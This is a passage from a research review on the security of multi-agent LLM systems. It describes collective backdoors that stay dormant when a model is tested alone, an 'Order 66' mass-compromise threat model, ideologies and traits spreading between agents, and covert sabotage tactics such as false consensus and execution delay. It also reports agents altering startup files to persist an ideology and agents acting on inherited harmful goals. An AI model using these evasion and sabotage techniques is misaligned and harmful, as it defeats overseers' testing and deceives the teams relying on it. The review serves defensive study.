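The attacker has to get altered weights into at least $T + 1$ agents. This may be easier than it sounds, because one altered file can poison a whole team, as with chat templates. A downloaded model with this backdoor would behave normally when tested alone, since it would see no cues. If a developer then used it for all eight agents in a fully connected team, each would see seven cues and the backdoor would activate as soon as they read one another's messages. Used this way, the threshold mainly lets the model distinguish a test on its own from work in a team. (This is an inference from the rule. Xiao and colleagues always describe a mix of poisoned and clean agents.)

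The cues are the attack's most visible weakness. Poisoned agents include a cue in 99.7% of their responses, even while dormant, so anyone reading a log would see several agents opening their messages with the same few phrases. A defender who knew the phrases could delete them, but an attacker could easily change them. Backdoors trained with other sets of phrases, or with a single phrase, had attack success rates of 80% to 100%. Xiao and colleagues' own defence, LATTE, instead looks for unusual changes in an agent's internal states.

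Nobody has shown that the method works with thresholds above three, or with subtler evidence, such as agents sharing an opinion. Each backdoored model was also trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on, so it is unclear whether the backdoor would work on unfamiliar tasks.

The planted behaviour is a fixed answer or tool call rather than a trait such as deceitfulness, which no single response could represent in the preference gap. An attacker might use many different examples of deceit instead, but the experiments don't show whether a trait would follow the threshold as closely as the answer "None" does.

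### The "Order 66" scenario

Matsuoka analyses a larger threat in which many agents share one dormant compromise. He names it after Order 66 in *Star Wars*, a command that turns an army of clones against its own commanders through hidden implants the soldiers already carry. In the AI version, a widely used model, add-on or shared memory contains a rule such as "delete every file and backup you can reach". Later an ordinary-looking email or document activates it in many agents at once, or infected agents pass it on to each other. Each agent responds to the signal without needing to count its peers.

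Matsuoka ran no new attack experiments. He breaks the scenario into conditions that must all hold: the rule is present and survives until needed, something triggers it, the agent has permission to act, valuable targets are within its reach, and recovery fails. The signal or the rule also has to reach enough agents. Other researchers' experiments support several of these steps separately. Researchers have planted the backdoors described earlier and, in laboratory tests, made malicious instructions spread between agents.

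Some steps have also occurred outside the laboratory. In July 2025, an attacker got an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, but a syntax error stopped the instruction from running. Matsuoka found no public case of the whole chain in evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026. He also warns that evidence for each step doesn't show that the steps would work together.

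His figures for how fast such a compromise could spread are purely illustrative. He assumes two groups of agents. One infected agent in the first group infects an average of 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the second. One in the second group infects 0.45 in its own group and 0.55 in the first. The infection would die out within either group alone, because each agent there infects fewer than one other. Infections passing back and forth can still keep it going, and this happens when

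$$bc > (1-a)(1-d)$$

where $a$ and $d$ are the rates within the two groups and $b$ and $c$ are the rates between them. Here $0.40 \times 0.55 = 0.22$, which is more than $0.25 \times 0.55 \approx 0.14$. The overall growth factor is 1.092 per generation, and a second set of assumed rates, for a system with better controls, gives 0.381. No measurement of real agents lies behind either number.

The two attacks need different defences. Fewer links between agents can keep a team below Xiao and colleagues' threshold, but they wouldn't stop an email that reaches every agent directly. Matsuoka puts more weight on permission checks that run outside the model and on backups that the agents can't alter. A permission check could also block a harmful tool call by one of Xiao and colleagues' poisoned agents, but it wouldn't stop four agents from voting for a wrong answer.

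## Traits that spread from agent to agent

An injected trait would be far more dangerous if it also changed agents that nobody had attacked. The joint danger rates in *PsySafe* can't show whether this happens, because the attack text often reached several agents directly. Later experiments alter one agent and measure the others. The altered agent could influence them by openly arguing for its views, by gradually drawing them toward its behaviour over a long conversation, or by passing on a preference through text with no visible connection to that preference.

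### Open persuasion

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put an ideology and an instruction to spread it into the role prompt of one agent. Five clean agents working on a shared coding project could receive that agent's messages. The ideologies were whale welfare, AI welfare, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI. A language model rewrote the prompts over several generations, guided by how well each version spread. A clean agent counted as infected only if its memory file ended up clearly advocating the ideology.

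An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideologies spread more widely, including among Claude Haiku agents. In one Gemini team, agents that had picked up an ideology stopped their coding work and altered startup files to keep it in place.

A second experiment tested whether an idea could survive many handovers. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, keeping only their files. Each newly infected agent went on to meet clean ones. If a meeting passes on the infection with probability $p$ and each infected agent meets $c$ clean agents, the infection grows when

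$$pc > 1$$

For messages that asked agents to carry out an action, such as running an unknown install script, $p$ was 55% when the infected agent had saved the message in a file that became part of its role prompt. Two meetings per agent would then be enough for growth. When the agent had saved the message in another file, $p$ was 17%, and growth would take six meetings per agent.

Ideologies survived less well because agents reworded them. One message about AI rights gradually became a general appeal to treat other minds as real and kept spreading in that form. Many of the versions that lasted included an instruction for each agent to copy the text exactly. Those cases were closer to copying a role prompt than to one agent picking up a disposition from another.

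Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the clean agents' role prompts prevented almost all infections, even after Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved new messages to get around it. They also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that the attempts were very successful.

### What defensive instructions cost

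A warning can also make agents suspicious of harmless requests. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured this cost in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent an instruction to carry out a dangerous reaction and recorded whether the team did so. Separately, they gave individual agents unusual but harmless requests. They compared defensive instructions with false memories, in which an agent "remembers" having handled a malicious request safely. These are averages over five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in percent:

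| Defence | Runs without the dangerous reaction | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Instruction to resist and stop the spread | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| False memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0 | 87.6 |

The instructions made the teams safer but much less cooperative. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of the harmless requests without a defence, but only 26.1% with the first instruction and 16.7% with the second. The false memories barely reduced cooperation, perhaps because a concrete example helps a model tell malicious requests from odd ones, but they were less reliable on weaker models. Teams of GPT-4o mini carried out the reaction in half of the runs with or without the memory of a simple refusal.

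The test used only six harmless requests, and accepting odd requests is not the same as working well together. Papadopoulos and colleagues' warning is narrower than a general instruction to be wary, so it may interfere less with cooperation. A developer who adds either one should still check how the team handles ordinary work.

### Cooperative seed agents

Persuasion can also spread good behaviour. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a "seed" agent to argue for cooperation and placed it among four unmodified teammates. Two teams of five play ten rounds. In each round a team discusses what to do and then votes to cooperate or defect. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points. If both defect, each loses 3. A team that defects alone gains 6 while the other loses 6. (Some rounds multiply these amounts.)

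In scenarios absent from the seed's training, teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, and one seed raised this to 62.2%. A Qwen seed also influenced agents from another model family, raising cooperation among Llama-3.1-8B agents from about 65% to 92%.

Most of the gain in cooperation came from the seed's arguments. When Hsing and colleagues limited the seed to stating its vote, cooperation with one seed fell from 62% to 38%. That is still above the baseline of 24.8%, so about a third of the gain came from the seed's bare recommendation and its own vote. With one seed on the team, 61 votes by unmodified agents shifted toward cooperation and 28 shifted away from it.

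Training an agent to cooperate can work better than prompting it. Hsing and colleagues had Kimi-K2, a larger model, generate arguments for cooperation, kept the ones that gave principled reasons, and fine-tuned the seed on them. The seed then did better than Kimi-K2, even when Kimi-K2 had a cooperative prompt. The researchers suggest this is because a prompt specifies what an agent should do, while the training examples also show how to win others over by answering objections and building on teammates' arguments. A strong model may not need the training, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did at least as well as the seed with the cooperative prompt.

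The paper's most striking result is a rise in successful trades from 21.6% to 91.5% in a survival simulation. All 100 agents in the better-performing group had the trained weights, so there were no unmodified agents to influence, and the result is not evidence of spread.

An attacker might use similar training to make a persuasive deceitful agent. That agent could have a harder time convincing others, though, because the cooperative seed was arguing for a choice that benefits both teams if both make it.

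### Drift during repeated games

An agent can also change without anyone trying to convert it. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. In each round, the players talk briefly, then choose whether to cooperate with each opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In one version, the rules include a threat to shut down the player with the lowest score.

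Chang and colleagues gave the agents yes-or-no questions about 12 traits before and after each game. Six were pro-social, such as agreeableness, and four were anti-social: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, willingness to manipulate people, and the belief that the ends justify the means. The other two concerned attitudes to risk. An agent's score on a trait is the share of its answers that match it.

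They tracked a default agent whose role prompt called it "a competitive game player". In uniform games, all three players had this prompt. In mixed games, one opponent's prompt also valued honesty and cooperation, while the other's told it to win by any means, including lies. Because playing the game can change an agent by itself, the best estimate of contagion is a difference between two changes:

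$$\text{contagion} \approx \Delta_{\text{mixed}} - \Delta_{\text{uniform}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the score after the game minus the score before it. The table averages the published changes for the four anti-social traits, in percentage points. The last two columns show mixed games in which the agent received a reminder before every response.

| Model | Uniform games | Mixed games | Mixed, role prompt repeated | Mixed, role prompt and trait reminder |
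|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | +42.0 | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | +33.5 | −2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +8.5 | −15.8 |

Contagion was about 25 points for Llama, 9 for DeepSeek and no more than 2 for the other two models. More than half of DeepSeek's rise also occurred when no player was malicious, so competition itself was probably the larger cause. The contagion estimate may be too low, since the benevolent player could have partly offset the malicious one. It also doesn't show that the default agent was imitating anyone, because an agent that opponents repeatedly betray could become more cynical without copying them.

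Repeating the role prompt made the drift worse. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model pays less attention to its role prompt as a conversation grows, but then repeating the prompt should have helped, and the conversations were short, averaging fewer than 2,000 tokens. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the default agent's kindness came from the model's training and not from its role prompt, which mentioned only competition and following the rules. Repeating that prompt would have strengthened the competitive part. Repeating a role prompt that asked for honesty might have reduced the drift.

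The remedy, steering with implicit traits, uses traits on which the agent scores above 85% before the game. It adds a statement expressing one of those traits, such as a belief in treating people kindly, after the repeated role prompt. With this reminder, Llama's anti-social scores rose by 10.0 points instead of 35.0, and DeepSeek's fell slightly. Llama's agreeableness dropped by 6 points, compared with 32 without any reminder and 46 when only the role prompt was repeated.

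These improvements may be overstated, because the reminders came from the question sets that Chang and colleagues used to measure the traits. An agent that has just read a statement about kindness is likely to agree with similar statements, even if it doesn't play more kindly. The frequency of reminders also mattered, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only game in which it was tested. When the reminder came before only a quarter of responses, DeepSeek's anti-social scores rose by 22.8 points, the same as with no reminder.

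### Numbers that carry a preference

A filter could catch a message that promotes an ideology or proposes a betrayal. It would have more trouble with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait by training on another model's apparently unrelated output. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) report that they gave a "teacher" model a trait, had it generate meaningless data such as number sequences, and fine-tuned a "student" model on that data. The student acquired the trait.

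Vir and Bhatnagar tested this in GPT-2 with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false statements. Their student model had learned to correct such statements, but after training on about 250 number sequences from a sycophantic teacher, it agreed with them about 94% of the time. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the number of sequences needed could be quite different in current systems.

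This route affects a team only if some agents train on others' output, but subliminal prompting needs no training. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested it in a chain of six agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. They first tried every three-digit number in a role prompt to find those that made the model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. For lions, one such number was 613. They then told the first agent to love the number and spread that love. Each agent talked only to its neighbours, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

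Afterwards they asked every agent for its favourite animal. Talking about *any* number could change the answers, so they compared the chosen numbers with random ones. These figures show how many times more often agents named the animal after conversations about a chosen number:

| Comparison with random numbers | Agent 0 (attacked) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
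| Lion, strongest of ten numbers | 65.6 | 24.7 | 23.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Lion, average of ten numbers | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Elephant, average of ten numbers | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The preference weakened with distance but did not always disappear. The effect was statistically significant for six of the ten animals at agent 3, five at agent 4 and three at agent 5. The averages are a better guide than the top row, which compares the best of ten chosen numbers with an average random one. Sending replies back along the chain made little difference.

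Weckbecker and colleagues found a tiny effect on truthfulness in a chain of three agents. They compared numbers that made the model answer more truthfully with numbers that made it answer less truthfully. On 684 questions about common misconceptions, the average gap in accuracy between the two was 1.0 percentage points for the first agent and 0.4 points, or about three questions, for the third. Conversations containing either kind of number had a larger effect, lowering the third agent's accuracy from 78.7% to about 74%. The gap between the two kinds was statistically significant, but an attacker would gain very little from it.

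Weckbecker and colleagues argue that the attack can evade both message filters and paraphrasing, although their main experiments did not test either defence. The messages never mention lions, but they contain an odd enthusiasm for a number, which a person reading the log would probably notice. The link between a number and an animal varies by model, so a group of agents running on different models should be harder to influence.

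### Goals that wait for an opportunity

None of these experiments gave an agent a trait that stayed hidden until a trigger appeared. Xiao and colleagues' collective backdoor had a trigger, but it spread an answer ("None") rather than a trait to some benign agents.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, came closer by studying goals that pass through memory from one session to another. They gave an agent a harmful goal that it could not yet carry out, for example because it lacked permission to delete files. A later agent with a neutral role prompt and an unrelated task inherited its memory and had the missing permission. In 58% of runs, the first agent saved the goal and the second acted on it. This happened in 18% of runs when the first agent's role prompt described only its values and not the goal. Some goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated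 work.

The opportunity is similar to a trigger, since the later agent acts only when the harmful action becomes possible. But the first agent's goal is active from the start, and the two agents never work together. The later agent may also be following a written note without adopting the first agent's values. A direct test would give one agent in a team a triggered trait and measure that trait in its clean teammates before the trigger, after it, and after the poisoned agent has left.

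## How topology changes the damage one agent can do

The experiments on spreading traits mostly varied what the poisoned agent said. The damage it does also depends on which agents receive its messages. Every extra link between agents gives the team another chance to correct a bad agent, but it can also carry the bad agent's messages to more of the team.

### One poisoned agent among five

Suppose five agents answer the same question, exchange answers and then revise them. One of them is poisoned and always argues for the same wrong answer. If a normal agent hears from $d$ others, including the poisoned one, then $1/d$ of the messages it receives are bad. For the standard shapes, this gives:

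| Position of the poisoned agent | Agents that hear it directly | Its share of what each of them hears |
|---|---|---|
| End of a chain | 1 | 1/2 |
| Middle of a chain | 2 | 1/2 |
| Anywhere in a ring | 2 | 1/2 |
| Leaf of a star | 1 (the hub) | 1/4 |
| Hub of a star | 4 | all |
| Anywhere in a fully connected team | 4 | 1/4 |

In the fully connected team, the wrong answer reaches everyone in one round, but each normal agent also receives three honest answers. An agent at the end of a chain sends its wrong answer to only one other agent, which receives just one honest answer alongside it. If that agent adopts the wrong answer, the next one also receives one wrong answer and one honest one. An error therefore spreads slowly in a chain, but each agent receives few honest answers to counter it.

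A poisoned hub is the worst case because it reaches all four leaves, which receive messages from no other agent. A poisoned leaf reaches only the hub, which can compare its answer with those of the other three leaves.

The links between agents hardly matter if the poisoned agent gives the team's final answer, because it can ignore the messages it receives. The table also treats all messages as equally persuasive, which is unrealistic for teams with different roles. A coder will usually follow a planner's instructions more readily than a tester's complaints.

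### Faulty workers in six systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in a team unreliable and measured how much worse the team's final output became. They used two methods to make the agent unreliable. The first rewrites the agent's role prompt so that it keeps doing its job but adds mistakes the other agents are unlikely to notice, which is close to an always-on injected trait. The second leaves the agent unchanged and uses a language model to put errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message.

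The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so even the newer model dates from 2024. The tasks were coding, mathematics, translation and judging which of two texts was better. Huang and colleagues sorted six existing systems into three structures:

| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final output | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (messages go one way) | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | Coder | Tester | 23.7% |
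| Flat (messages go both ways, with no leader) | Camel, SPP | Assistant or programmer | User agent or AI assistant | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical (some one-way and some two-way links) | MAD, AgentVerse | Debater or solver | Judge or critic | 5.5% |

The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. The size of the hierarchical drop is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which can't average to 5.5%.

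It is also unclear whether hierarchy itself protects a team. Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer before deciding. In MAD, a debate system, one of the two debaters was faulty and the judge saw both debaters' answers. In the linear systems, only one agent wrote the code, so there was no second version to compare it with. The benefit may therefore come from having two agents do the same work, which a designer could arrange without a hierarchy. The main comparison also did not include a faulty judge.

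The mix of tasks may also have favoured the hierarchical systems. Both ran all four tasks, while one linear and one flat system ran only coding, where a faulty agent did the most damage (a 22.6% drop, compared with 4.7% to 9.9% on the other tasks). This could have inflated the average drops for linear and flat systems, but it wouldn't explain the gap between those two.

Rewriting the role prompt did more damage in teams that used a stronger model. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, it reduced performance by an average of 11.4 with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o more reliably made subtle mistakes, and its equally capable teammates did not make up for them.

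Subtle errors generally did more damage than obvious ones. Code that ran but did the wrong thing, for example, was more harmful than code with broken syntax. In a few cases, an obvious error improved the result, because another agent asked for a correction and the faulty agent also fixed an older mistake.

### Misinformation in five network shapes

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the agents' jobs the same and changed only the links between them. Six agents answered the same questions over ten rounds, and one attacker defended a wrong answer throughout. In the first round, the agents answered independently. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

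The score is the average accuracy of the five normal agents. The attacker's answers don't count, and no agent or vote produces a final answer for the team.

The five shapes also differ in where the attacker sits. The network measures in the paper's appendix fit an attacker at the end of the chain, at the root of the tree and at the hub of the star. They also imply that the outer agents of the "star" had links to their neighbours, so that it looked like a wheel. These are the accuracies in the first and tenth rounds, in percent:

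| Shape | Links | Attacker's position | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | End | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Ring | 6 | Any | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Tree | 5 | Root | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star with an outer ring | 10 | Hub | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Fully connected | 15 | Any | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

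Yu and colleagues conclude that better-connected teams are more vulnerable to misinformation. Their main example is the star, whose result on facts fell by 29.7% in relative terms. But the fully connected team had the most links and still did better on facts than the ring, tree or star. The tree had as many links as the chain but ended nine points lower.

The attacker's position explains these results better. At the hub of the wheel, it sent messages to all five normal agents and supplied a third of the messages each one received. In the fully connected team, it also sent messages to all five, but supplied only a fifth of what each received. At the end of the chain, it sent messages to only one agent.

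On mathematics, the fully connected team comes first, the star rises from last to second, and the chain falls to fourth, just ahead of the tree. The gap between first and last is under three points, or about three of the 113 questions, so it may be noise. The fully connected team's score rose from 87.1% to 89.6% by the third round, as the agents corrected one another's mistakes, and then drifted down to 85.8% as the attacker kept arguing. Stopping after three rounds would have given the team the benefit without most of the harm.

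The number of rounds also matters on facts. After the second round the five shapes were within 2.5 points of each other, but by the tenth they were 17 points apart.

The fully connected team's advantage on mathematics disappeared with more attackers. Its accuracy fell from 89.4% with no attackers to 44.3% with five. The chain held up best at five of the six attacker counts tested.

Topology hardly affected the damage when the attacker promoted something openly objectionable. On statements expressing stereotypes, the normal agents' accuracy stayed above 99% in every topology. The attacker's own accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the fully connected team but peaked at 10.9% in the tree, so more links helped the normal agents influence the attacker.

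Yu and colleagues also gave five of six GPT-3.5 Turbo agents the dark personality text from *PsySafe*. The sixth agent's messages scored 0.10 for toxicity, while the other five averaged 0.92. The cruel personality did not spread from five agents to the sixth, whereas a plausible false claim from just one agent often spread.

### Why the chain comes first in one study and last in the other

The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that network structure affects how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. Both studies support that claim, but their results differ on which structure is safest. The chain lost the most in Huang and colleagues' experiments and the least in two of Yu and colleagues' three tests.

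In Huang and colleagues' chain, each agent depends on the previous one's work, so a faulty coder damages the only program the team has. In Yu and colleagues' chain, every agent can answer the question alone, and the attacker at the end has to persuade one neighbour after another. Huang and colleagues scored the finished product, while Yu and colleagues scored how many normal agents kept the right answer. A chain can therefore stop an error from spreading widely and still produce a bad program.

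The results for trees conflict for a similar reason. Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems did well when the faulty agent was a worker below the decision maker, while the tree in *NetSafe* did badly when the attacker was at the root. In their study of private data leaks, Liu and colleagues treat the positions of the attacker and target as separate from the shape of the network, which makes such results easier to compare.

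Later evidence supports the finding that hubs are dangerous. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that false claims spread least in rings, more in fully connected networks and most in networks where a few agents hold most of the links. In *NetSafe*'s tests on facts, however, the ring did slightly worse than the fully connected team, so the ranking of those two is less certain than the danger of hubs.

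### Harmful content that enters at the edge

The attacker may not get to choose a central position. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested content that enters through an agent that reads web pages or files and must pass through other agents before it reaches one with more powerful tools. They used three frameworks and three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Averaging their results for harmful instructions over all nine combinations gives these attack success rates:

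| Topology | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Star | 61% |
| Tree | 57% |
| Ring | 53% |
| Chain | 49% |
| Mesh (agents linked to one another without a central one) | 48% |

The star and tree were again the most vulnerable, although this time the content started at the edge. One likely reason is that the content can travel between any two leaves through a single intermediary. A mesh also has short routes, so distance can't be the whole explanation. Results varied less between topologies than between models. In a star, attacks succeeded in about 52% of cases with GPT-4o and 71% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

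Liang and colleagues compared the meaning of each agent's output with the original instruction to see how well the content survived. In a star of seven GPT-4o agents, four agents' outputs stayed close to the instruction, while similarity fell sharply for the other three. Summarising and rewording by intermediate agents therefore gives some protection, but not enough to rely on.

The proposed defence, T-Guard, checks whether an outward-facing agent's reports match what it saw. It then estimates how far any contamination could have spread and restricts agents with low trust scores from risky actions, such as changing important files or contacting other agents. In preliminary tests, it blocked 94.8% of the attacks' spread. The restrictions could interrupt legitimate work if the trust scores are wrong.

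### When the user is the attacker

Another comparison starts from a different threat. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to teams with no compromised agents and counted how often the team completed them. These are the percentages for GPT-4o, with four specialist agents in each team:

| Task | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
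|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing (100 requests) | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Coding (160 requests) | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| Desktop use (44 requests) | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

The star was the riskiest team for browsing and the safest for coding and desktop use, though the desktop figures are based on only two to seven completed requests per column. Hagag and colleagues attribute the differences to which agents can see the whole request. In the browsing star, the central agent handed out single steps, such as a click, and no specialist could tell what the steps would accomplish together. In the mesh, each agent saw the goal and could refuse. In the coding chain, the later agents received what looked like an ordinary specification.

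These results suggest that the model can matter more than the team's structure. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browsing requests and none of the coding ones, however the team divided its roles. The results don't overturn the earlier rankings, because refusing a harmful request is a different problem from spotting a teammate's mistake. These experiments did not test whether GPT-5.4 would be equally good at resisting a teammate's plausible falsehood.

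### Managers, judges and reviewers

Faulty agents seem to do more harm when they give instructions than when they follow them. Huang and colleagues compared the two cases on coding problems, rewriting an agent's role prompt to make it faulty. With a faulty product manager, the MetaGPT team solved 22.0% of the problems, compared with 26.8% with a faulty coder. With a faulty user agent, which gives the instructions, the Camel team solved 25.3%, compared with 29.3% with a faulty assistant. Each gap is about seven or eight problems out of 164. Camel's user agent also produces the final output, which may partly explain its greater effect.

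A corrupted judge can do more damage than a coordinated attack. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, the rate at which undefended agents adopted false claims rose from 16.7% in the first round to 18.1% in the second when the judge was corrupted. Under a coordinated attack, it fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. Corrections from other agents seem to work less well against the agent that evaluates them.

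An honest manager can contain some attacks, but it is not a dependable safeguard. When Hagag and colleagues put a central planner in front of a single browsing agent, the share of harmful requests completed fell from 10% to 5%, because the planner refused more of them. With two specialists instead of one, the share rose to 38%. On coding tasks, adding a planner made things worse even with a single worker.

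A hub can also be a convenient place to stop an attack. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a case in which an attack came from a leaf of a star but the detector wrongly flagged the hub. Because the leaves could reach each other only through the hub, cutting its outgoing links still stopped the attack, though it would also have stopped the team's legitimate messages.

A reviewer alone does not protect a team from a faulty agent. Self-collaboration included an honest tester, yet its coding accuracy fell from 76.2% to 43.3% when the coder was faulty. Comments in the code can also mislead reviewers. In all six systems, a comment that a bug had been fixed could lead agents to accept code that still contained it.

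Huang and colleagues then tried two additions. The Challenger is an instruction in every agent's role prompt to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message, looks for errors and corrects them before passing it on. These are the accuracies for Self-collaboration on coding, in percent:

| Condition | No addition | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
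| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten role prompt | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors added to messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With a rewritten role prompt, the two together recovered 96.4% of the lost accuracy. The Challenger alone recovered most of it, and lowered accuracy by less than two points when nothing was wrong. Evidently the agents could find many of the mistakes but had not been checking for them under their original prompts.

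The Inspector can rewrite every message, so a poisoned Inspector would have more power than a poisoned hub. Neither addition was tested against an attacker who knew about it. The tests used mistakes in code, which are easier to check than a misleading judgement.

### Choosing a structure

Designers can draw firmer conclusions about an agent's position in the network than about the network's shape. An agent that reads untrusted web pages, or runs on a model from an unknown source, should not also be the hub, the planner or the final decision maker. Important work should be done twice, independently, so that the decision maker can compare the results. The two versions should preferably come from different models, since one altered model file could corrupt both. Giving agents explicit permission to object is easy enough to try in most teams. Designers should add extra rounds of discussion only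 when they have a reason to, because those rounds can give a persistent attacker more time to persuade the other agents.

The choice between a chain, a ring and a mesh depends on the task. A team that votes on factual questions needs to stop errors from spreading, while a team that builds one program needs someone to catch errors before delivery. A useful test is to make each agent faulty in turn, keep everything else the same, and measure both the final output and the other agents' answers.

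That test would still miss an attack that needs several poisoned agents. The extra links that help a team correct one faulty member could also supply enough cues to activate a backdoor like Xiao and colleagues'. Their three-cue version would stay dormant in a ring.

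## Finding hidden intentions by questioning agents

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a defender watching a working team does not know which agent is faulty, and the harmful agent may seem as helpful as the others. Two detectors from 2025 look for evidence in what the agents write. AgentXposed profiles each agent's personality and interrogates the suspicious agents, while PeerGuard has agents check one another's reasoning.

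### Four kinds of hidden sabotage

AgentXposed's developers first designed four kinds of sabotage for an agent that appears to cooperate:

- In suboptimal fixation, the agent keeps recommending an inferior solution and gives sensible-sounding reasons for it.
- In reframing, it gradually shifts the discussion until the team is solving a slightly different problem.
- In false consensus, it presents invented facts as settled knowledge.
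- In execution delay, it adds long and unnecessary analysis that wastes resources without changing the answer.

They placed one saboteur at a random position in teams running on GPT-4o mini. Each team answered 100 questions from each of six sets, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, biographies and coding. In centralised teams, a coordinator planned the work and made the decisions. In decentralised teams, equals discussed the question and voted. In layered teams, an analyst passed work to a solver and then to a validator. These are the average scores over the six sets, in percent, with the increase in tokens under execution delay:

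| Structure | No saboteur | Suboptimal fixation | Reframing | False consensus | Execution delay | Extra tokens under delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 70.7 | 61.7 | 63.5 | 61.3 | 71.0 | 25% |
| Decentralised | 75.8 | 67.2 | 64.2 | 57.0 | 74.5 | 56% |
| Layered | 75.8 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 63.7 | 74.7 | 49% |

False consensus did the most damage in every structure, though only narrowly in centralised and layered teams. In decentralised teams, it cut coding success from 84% to 55%. Centralised teams lost the least on average, perhaps because the coordinator made most of the decisions and was only sometimes the saboteur. Reframing cut layered teams' accuracy on school mathematics from 94% to 69%, although the developers also describe these teams as robust, including in mathematics.

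In decentralised teams facing a reframing saboteur, coding success fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. It also fell as the discussion grew longer.

### Personality profiles and interrogation

AgentXposed uses HEXACO, a personality model with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The developers chose it because people who score low on honesty-humility tend to deceive and exploit others.

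A language model acting as judge first gives each agent a baseline score out of 10 on each dimension. It infers the scores from the agent's role and early messages, whereas the doctor agent in *PsySafe* relied on a questionnaire. The judge then updates the scores after each turn. If $s_{i,t}^{(k)}$ is agent $i$'s score on dimension $k$ after turn $t$, its average deviation from the baseline is

$$\Delta_{i,t} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left|s_{i,t}^{(k)} - s_{i,0}^{(k)}\right|$$

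An agent becomes a suspect when its deviation exceeds 1. For example, if its honesty-humility falls from 7 to 3, its agreeableness from 7 to 5 and its conscientiousness from 8 to 7, the deviation is 7/6, or about 1.17.

The last stage adapts the Reid technique, a method of criminal interrogation. The detector asks about contradictions, presents evidence of deception and plays down the offence to make an admission easier. Each question builds on earlier answers. The judge rescores the agent after each reply, and the size of the deviation determines the verdict.

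In one example, an agent argued that the answer to a history question was the Battle of Uhud, when the correct answer was the Battle of Badr. It cited a few controversial historians and ignored the evidence against them. The judge lowered three of its scores and the interrogation began. The agent became conciliatory but still avoided the counterevidence.

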